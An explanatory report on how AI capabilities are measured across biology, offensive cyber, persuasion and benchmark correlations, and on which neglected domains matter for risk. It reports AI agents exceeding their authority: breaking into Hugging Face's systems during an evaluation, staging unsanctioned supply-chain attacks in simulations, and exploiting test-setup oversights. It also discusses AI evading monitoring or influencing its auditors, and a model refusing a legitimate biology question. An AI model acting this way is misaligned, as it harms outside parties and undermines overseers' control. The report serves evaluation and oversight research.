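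OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when Active Site's participants were already at work. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. A model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting out of caution.

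*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) defends acting before the trial evidence is in, because missing a real biological danger does far more harm than raising a false alarm. If missing the danger is 1,000 times worse, safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of the danger is above about 0.1%. A trial in which nine people finish can't push the probability below that, so the safeguards should stay even if the language models did poorly in the trial. Trials matter more for decisions with greater downsides, such as whether to withhold a model altogether.

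False alarms do have a drawback, because a refusal can send a legitimate researcher to an open-weight model. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) describes asking several models about a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist graded two of the open-weight models above Claude Opus 5. This example involved only one question and one grader.

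Someone who intends harm could make the same switch. RAND found that the open-weight models it tested were comparable in capability to the leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

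## Offensive cyber capability, a dangerous domain that is easy to score

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. It is the main exception to the idea that dangerous abilities are hard to measure. OpenAI's framework and the EU code both treat cyberattacks as a severe risk, yet a program can score most tests of this ability. Researchers can simulate a network, tell a model to attack it, and find out within days whether the model can break in, whereas a laboratory trial takes months.

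### How a program grades an attack

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Evaluators hide a secret string, called a flag, in a system with a weakness, and a model that exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it. The scoring program only has to check whether the submitted text matches the flag. Since the flag is practically impossible to guess, submitting it is good evidence that the model got in.

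Evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. A program can record how many steps the model completes, so a failed attack still yields a score.

Cyber tests don't need human participants either, because the model can do the whole job. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) revisits an earlier RAND study in which people using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them, and the benefit of AI wasn't statistically significant. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two Claude models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and people helped only when a process got stuck.

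Runs on a range cost more, but not much more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows a model up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of such a run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Ten runs with Opus would cost about $850, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial of novices. Building a range is more expensive than running models on it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its latest one.

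Capturing a flag shows that a model got in, but not how it did so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two scenarios in which the model found the answer through an oversight in the test setup. After OpenAI fixed the oversights, the model solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. A shortcut would serve a real attacker just as well as the intended route, unless it exists only in the test.

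### A trend that outran its tasks

AISI tracks progress with a collection of short cyber tasks, each with an estimate of how long an expert needs to complete it. Like METR, it calculates time horizons, but it focuses on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they belong to a new, faster trend.

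The tasks are now too easy to provide much more information. Only six take an expert eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI can still calculate time horizons only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on its cyber ranges. This keeps results comparable over time but makes every model look weaker than it is. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

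AISI left the more realistic ranges out of its trend because it had only two when it published, so even in cyber the best-known trend comes from the simpler tests.

One of those two ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The table includes later results, such as those for Zero Energy, a much better protected network that AISI introduced in December.

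| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

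The rise from three successes to six could be luck, because with ten runs each, the 30-percentage-point difference has a standard error of about 21 points. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version never did. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close, on average, to completing The Last Ones.

Zero Energy's designers left no deliberate route through the network, and AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards turned off. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol's results is far too large to be chance.

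The success rate went straight from zero to 100%, so it can't show which Astra model is better, but time and cost still can. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

Frequent measurement gave OpenAI some warning. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.

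In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds for capture-the-flag challenges, attacks on real web applications, and cyber ranges. It passed 12 of 15 range scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex.

These results are less decisive than they look. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries, so one with a 10% chance per try would pass 81% of the time. OpenAI had withheld the High label from GPT-5.2-Codex because it wasn't consistent enough, but on the web application test, meant to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. With 34 challenges and three tries at each, the gap is about three tries. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges on its test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. OpenAI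 calls passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient, and says it chose the label as a precaution.

The evidence for the next level, "Critical", was stronger. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that it had. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal.

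Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and produced working attacks. The assessment therefore involved human judgment, but the experts could check definitively whether an attack worked.

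OpenAI responded by limiting Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with access for more defenders to follow. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI announced the Critical capability 25 days after it began to suspect it.

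Easily scored tests also help show how much time such restrictions give defenders. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Restricting access to a closed model may therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly.

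### Defenders and targets

A captured flag is weaker evidence about attacks on real organizations, where people may be watching the network. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team responded to the attack. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

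The scores can also understate the danger. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI thinks its tests underestimate what the models can do.

Adding human defenders to the tests would remove much of their cost advantage. Sperisen and colleagues say that such tests are needed but are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. If two defenders, each paid $100 an hour, watched a 15-hour run, they would cost $3,000, about 18 times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. Evaluators would also need several teams of defenders to separate the model's ability from the defenders' mistakes, so cyber tests would begin to resemble persuasion tests, where every measurement depends on the people involved.

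Evaluators also choose the target and the goal. A criminal must decide which organization to attack, how to get in, and how to profit from it. In AISI's ranges, the attacker generally starts with access to the network. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would still have to gain that access and avoid or outpace the security team. A hidden token can't be used to score how well a model chooses its target, because that depends on what the attack would gain and what the alternatives were.

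### Staying within the authorized scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation went outside their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Astra wasn't involved in the incident, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident separately from the evidence of Astra's abilities.

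A cyber capability score measures what a model can do when told to attack, not whether it stays within its instructions. The chance that an agent does unauthorized damage is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A model that tries 1% of the time and succeeds in 90% of attempts is more likely to do unauthorized damage (0.9%) than one that tries half the time and succeeds in 1% of attempts (0.5%). Cyber benchmarks provide evidence only about the chance of success.

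After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in other simulated evaluations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

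Both results can be correct, because conduct may depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI planted particular temptations, while AISI had language models simulate whole scenarios. To measure how often a model exceeds its authority, a monitor would have to test many kinds of situation and decide in each what the model had permission to do, which is harder to automate than checking a flag.

### Danger or convenience?

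Cyber may be well covered because it is dangerous or because it is easy to score. Ease of scoring alone would not explain AISI's choices. AISI has tracked cyber progress since 2023, long before models could attack a whole network, and says it does so to help governments prepare. It also spent five months on Zero Energy when it could have written additional simple challenges.

Social engineering, or deceiving people into giving up information or access, is part of cyber risk, but testing it requires human subjects. An early NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2025, singled out reconnaissance and social engineering as areas where AI helps attackers. Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks* reports that a later assessment, covering the period to 2027, warned of more convincing phishing messages.

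Cyber tests seem to include less social engineering than we would expect if danger alone determined coverage. AISI describes its 96 short tasks as covering technical skills such as finding software flaws and cryptography. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive. OpenAI acknowledges that capture-the-flag challenges miss phishing and the use of false personas.

Research on how AI systems influence people is separate from the cyber evaluations. AISI publishes some of it under the heading "Human Influence", including a June 2026 test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Some AISI researchers also worked on the persuasion experiments. The cyber trend includes none of these results, and success at changing someone's opinion of a policy may not predict success at getting a password from them.

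Measuring phishing directly would be much more expensive than running a cyber range. If one model's messages deceive 10% of recipients and a newer model's deceive 13%, a reliable comparison would take about 1,800 people per model, by the sample-size rule for persuasion experiments. Recipients who knew about the study would be more suspicious than usual, and testing people without their knowledge raises ethical problems.

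OpenAI has a risk-based reason to give phishing less attention. In its threat model, OpenAI classes phishing as conventional abuse, along with other simple and opportunistic crime, and is most concerned about sustained campaigns that could cause severe harm. This distinction is reasonable for phishing on its own but less convincing for phishing that starts a major campaign, since OpenAI lists phishing and personas among the abilities that turn isolated technical successes into large-scale operations.

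Monitors probably track cyber capability because it is dangerous, but ease of scoring explains much of how often and how directly they measure it. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in both biology and cyber. It tested cyber by having the model carry out attacks on simulated systems, but for biology it reported results from four sets of written questions.

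## Whether scores in mathematics and code predict the other domains

If one general ability accounts for most of what AI systems can do, a monitor doesn't need to measure every domain. A mathematics score would also be a rough measure of persuasion or laboratory knowledge, and recruiting thousands of participants to test those directly would add little.

Psychologists make a similar inference about people. Someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and the general factor behind these results predicts job performance, which takes far longer to observe. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer puts the share at 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, code and science.

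In its simplest form, the argument treats a model's score on a benchmark, measured relative to other models, as

score = λ × G + e

Here G is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it (from 0 to 1), and e is everything specific to that benchmark. The correlation between scores on two benchmarks is then λ₁ × λ₂. If λ is 0.85 for both, the correlation is about 0.72, close to what researchers find.

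### How well benchmarks predict one another

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The average across 15 benchmarks was 0.73. (In its summary of the same analysis, Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 and calls 0.73 the median.) Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a coding score is almost as good a guide to a mathematics score as a second mathematics test.

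If we treat 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, one benchmark explains 0.73² = 53% of the variance in another, which reduces the typical prediction error by only about a third. An average over many benchmarks should predict better, because what is specific to each one partly cancels out.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others, using 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are stand-ins for paid work, including the version of GDPval that models grade. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the average of the other 11. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three separate factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods.

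This is good evidence for the defence, since at least one of the hidden benchmarks consists of open-ended office work. But the other 11 always included the remaining three work benchmarks, and Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a stronger test. A prediction from release timing and scale alone explained 46%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's confidence in a general ability led it to combine benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

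σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time horizons, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an index of 150 should score σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72%.

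The index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The benchmarks extend beyond mathematics and code, ranging from FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified to chess puzzles and a complex board game that tests whether AI can learn from experience. However, Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out Elo-style ratings such as those from WebDev Arena, where people choose the better of two websites. The rule doesn't require automatic scoring, but it excludes a common way of reporting human judgments of open-ended work. Epoch AI also favours widely used benchmarks, so the index probably reflects some of the field's preferences.

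Even easily scored domains can be missing from a general capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber version. Epoch AI also produces versions for mathematics and software engineering. None of these versions can show whether one domain is improving faster than another over the long term, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

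### Strong at agentic coding, weaker at mathematics

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number would miss. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight, as we would expect of a general ability.

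The second component is only borderline significant. It gives positive weights to tests of office tasks and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. A monitor who tracked only mathematics would therefore have somewhat underrated Claude as an agent, even though a program can score both kinds of work. The difference may be shrinking. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index scores, while Claude's advantage in software remained.

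Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers must do separate work for each ability, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities.

A narrow set of indicators is defensible only in something like the deep world. In the contingent world, an ability that no developer works on could lag far behind mathematics, and a developer who started training models to persuade could make them much more persuasive without raising their mathematics scores. Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for the contingent world. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more convincing, but this evidence is also inconclusive, because the training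 might improve other abilities too.

### Everything improves with time

Correlations between benchmark scores across several years of models may mostly reflect progress over time. Similarly, height predicts vocabulary well among children aged 2 to 12, because older children are taller and know more words, but it predicts very little among seven-year-olds. The formula for general ability also works with release date in place of G, so two benchmarks that each correlate at 0.85 with release date, and have nothing else in common, still correlate at 0.72 with each other.

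Epoch AI acknowledges this problem. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in age in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common, and with that few, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98. The average correlation is therefore more informative than that of any single pair.

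Researchers have tried to remove the effect of release date or model scale on the agreement between benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the first of three factors accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share before adjustment for release date, and 59.6% after. This drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), in which adjusting for model scale reduced the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48. Release date and scale therefore explain some of the agreement, but apparently not all of it. Adjusting for release date may also remove too much, because newer models really are better.

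Krakauer instead compared models from the same period on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onward. This could mean that models have become more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish that. Saturation could also lower the correlations, because once every model scores near the maximum, most of the remaining differences are noise.

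A more basic problem for a monitor is that correlation doesn't measure growth. Suppose four successive models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in mathematics and 20, 22, 24 and 26 in persuasion. The correlation is perfect, yet mathematics improves ten times as fast. To use the mathematics score as a substitute, the monitor would have to measure persuasion at least twice to learn the conversion, then check occasionally that it still held.

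### Domains that are missing from the data

These correlations come from existing benchmarks, most of which are automatically scored. They can't show how an ability correlates with others if few models have a score for it. A strong general factor may also mean that the tests are too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a limitation of current evaluation, because many benchmarks measure the same thing.

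The earlier paper *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gave the same reason for caution. It found a general factor stronger than the one usually found in people, but suggested that the similarity of the tests had somewhat inflated it. It did not call the factor "artificial general intelligence", because a system would be expected to demonstrate that on spatial as well as verbal tests.

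Experiments in domains that are expensive to test give reasons to doubt that scores in mathematics and code predict performance there. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the post-training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so scores on a test of factual accuracy could fall as persuasiveness rose. In biology, models scored high on written tests but didn't clearly help novices in the laboratory. Neither result rules out a general ability, since a better model might still be more persuasive and more helpful in a laboratory if everything else stayed the same, but both show that other factors can matter a great deal.

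Researchers could test the defence by assessing many models on an ability that is expensive to measure and comparing the results with a general index. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.73 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The conversations for a persuasion study would cost about £50,000, using the earlier figures of 900 participants per model and £2.80 per conversation. The models would also need to be from about the same time, or the correlation could again reflect general progress.

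Epoch AI suggests a cheaper test, in which researchers find an unusual benchmark that models can't have trained on and check whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

### Two experiments on training

Training experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can improve a model in one domain and measure the effect on the others. If developers find it easiest to train on tasks that a program can check, as Wei's "verifier's law" implies, such training is also the most likely to raise scores in mathematics and code more than in other domains. Two research teams reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

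*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of 18 open-weight models from before and after other developers trained them with reinforcement learning. The models had between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" fields such as medicine, law and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others.

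Around these averages, the changes outside the training domains ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24, and six of the 18 models improved. Eight models got worse even in the domains they had trained on, so they had no gain to transfer. The pattern is clearer by subject, with models trained on mathematics, code or both gaining 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code but losing 0.3 in the knowledge-intensive fields.

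Because the 18 models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy per domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points across the other two domains. It improved at code, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive fields. The result evidently depends on the starting model, because a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

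*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned to imitate correct worked answers from a larger model. The table shows accuracy in percent. Its imitation results are for the version that learned from answers the larger model wrote in "thinking" mode.

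| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Worked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

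The two copies improved by similar amounts on AIME, but the one that imitated worked answers lost a good deal of ability elsewhere, while the one trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changed the model less. On IFEval, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of answers from the larger model's "non-thinking" mode. The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, attributes the better transfer to learning from the model's own attempts, whether or not the training method is reinforcement learning.

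### Do the experiments disagree?

Most of the conflict comes from the papers' different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compare a model's performance outside its training domain before and after training. Huan and colleagues mainly found that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation, which could be true even if it transferred poorly. Both teams found that training on mathematics can improve coding. Huan and colleagues' model gained 43 points on AIME but only 2.6 in medicine, the only one of Hu and colleagues' knowledge-intensive fields that also appears in the table.

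The two studies still partly disagree, because mathematics training reduced accuracy in other domains for Hu and colleagues but raised it for Huan and colleagues. The starting models may explain this. Hu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could already follow instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues began with a base model that hadn't been trained to do so. Such a model can fail a test by answering in the wrong form. Its jump from 10.7% to 65.4% in planning may therefore reflect better-formed answers as well as better planning, especially since training by imitation produced a similar jump.

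This matters for how much transfer Huan and colleagues report. They divide the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transfer = (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

For four tests that need little reasoning, such as tests of following instructions, the transfer is 29%. But CoQA started at only 10%, so its rise to 28.2% counts as a relative gain of 182%. Without CoQA, the transfer falls to about 5%. Reinforcement learning on mathematics apparently neither harmed nor improved these abilities much.

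### From small models to frontier models

These experiments isolate an effect that is hard to see in commercial models, because developers train those models on many domains at once. When a new frontier model improves at both mathematics and law, outsiders can't tell whether the mathematics training helped with law or the developer also trained it on legal work. Researchers can train a small model only on mathematics and test whether it improves at law, but the result may not hold for a much larger model.

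Hu and colleagues found that, within the same model families, larger models improved more in their training domains than outside them. Larger models may know more about other fields, which could help them apply improved reasoning there, but the study found no sign of this. Its largest model had 32 billion parameters, and developers mostly don't publish the sizes of frontier models, so nobody can say how far beyond that size the pattern would have to hold to include them.

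Evidence from frontier models is less controlled. Claude's long-standing weakness in mathematics suggests that heavy investment in agentic coding doesn't automatically make a model exceptional at mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better at engineering than at scientific judgment in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. But neither case shows how much worse the models would have been without their training on checkable tasks.

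Both training experiments also measured transfer only to tests scored by accuracy, so they can't show whether rewarding a model for correct mathematics makes it more persuasive or better at choosing research questions. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics, leave another unchanged, and have people judge how persuasive each copy is or how well it chooses research questions. They would need to run the comparison only once for each training method.

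## Whether the neglected domains matter most for risk

If scores in mathematics and code are an unreliable guide to other abilities, a monitor has to decide which of those abilities are worth measuring. That depends on how AI is most likely to cause serious harm, and people who study AI risk disagree about this.

The table compares the domains. The last column shows whether cheap measures have overstated or understated AI's capability so far.

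| Domain | What a credible observation requires | Harm it bears on | Cheap measures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A correct answer or a checked proof | Little directly | Understate progress once a test saturates |
| Coding | Review by a project's maintainers | Faulty software, runaway AI research | Overstated |
| Office work | Comparison by experts in the occupation | Serious errors, such as a wrong diagnosis | Unknown, though METR suspects overstatement |
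| Persuasion | Conversations with people, and a control group | Election interference, scams | Unknown |
| Scientific judgment | Experts who know the research question well | Runaway AI research | Overstated, on two papers |
| Long-horizon strategy | A real project that lasts for months | Long criminal campaigns, AI that evades control | Unknown |
| Laboratory work | A trial with novices in a laboratory | Biological weapons | Probably overstated for mid-2025 models |
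| Offensive cyber | An attack on a realistic, defended network | Theft, damage to critical systems | Unknown |

Inexpensive measures seem to have overstated capability in the three domains where someone has checked them against more expensive evidence. This evidence is the maintainers' reviews in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. But three cases don't establish a general rule. Researchers may be more willing to fund an expensive study when they already suspect that a benchmark overstates capability, and none of these studies tested the newest models.

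An overstated ability can still be dangerous, so the direction of the error doesn't settle which domains deserve the most attention.

### Harm through people and physical work

One view is that the neglected domains matter most, because serious harm usually has to pass through people, institutions or physical work. An influence campaign fails if nobody changes their mind, and a written recipe for a virus is harmless until someone follows it successfully.

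Hackenburg and colleagues give some reasons to think persuasion matters for risk. They warn that campaigns and lobbying firms with the best AI could defeat rivals who have stronger arguments, and that scammers would no longer need many human workers. They also say an AI system with harmful aims might influence the people who audit it. In that case, weak evidence on persuasion would undermine the evidence on every other ability that auditors assess.

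*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that safety depends on how systems, users and circumstances interact, which a test of the model alone misses. Of the 210 safety benchmarks reviewed, 170 (81%) tested only risks that researchers already understood, such as bias or known ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen risks. Most relied on preset prompts that were easy to score. The review shows that streetlight bias affects safety tests too, but it doesn't show that the untested risks are larger.

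Companies' own policies also leave a gap around manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It calls the company's approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and sets no capability levels for that risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing before release. Monitoring can reveal a coordinated campaign, but perhaps only after it has reached many people. When OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion in 2025, its recent models had already reached "medium" risk on the company's scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

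Benchmarks also neglect plenty of harmless work, so neglect alone is not evidence that a domain is dangerous. Persuasion's importance to risk also depends on how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's governance framework counts single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than in its Preparedness Framework. A $2 billion fraud would meet only the lower threshold.

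### Harm through code

The opposite view is that the easily scored domains matter most, because the most severe risks would arise through software. OpenAI comes close to this position in its Preparedness Framework. Of the three areas it tracks most closely, two involve software (cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), and the third is biology and chemistry.

Both software-based areas could make other risks worse. OpenAI warns that a model able to evade monitoring and containment could undermine the company's ability to track and limit every other risk. Self-improvement could bring new dangers faster than people can adapt their oversight. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement would be producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the earlier model of weights and growth, progress in AI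 research would raise growth in all the other domains.

Cheap tests have also provided useful warnings. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that cyber benchmarks were arguably a cause for alarm before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also suggests that a comprehensive set of benchmarks for AI research could provide early warning of runaway growth in capabilities.

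Whether AI research could lead to runaway progress depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback with elasticities, the percentage changes in one quantity that result from a 1% change in another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output improves AI by 0.8%. The initial 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, for a total of about 1.7%. The gains shrink because the product of the elasticities is below 1. If it were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

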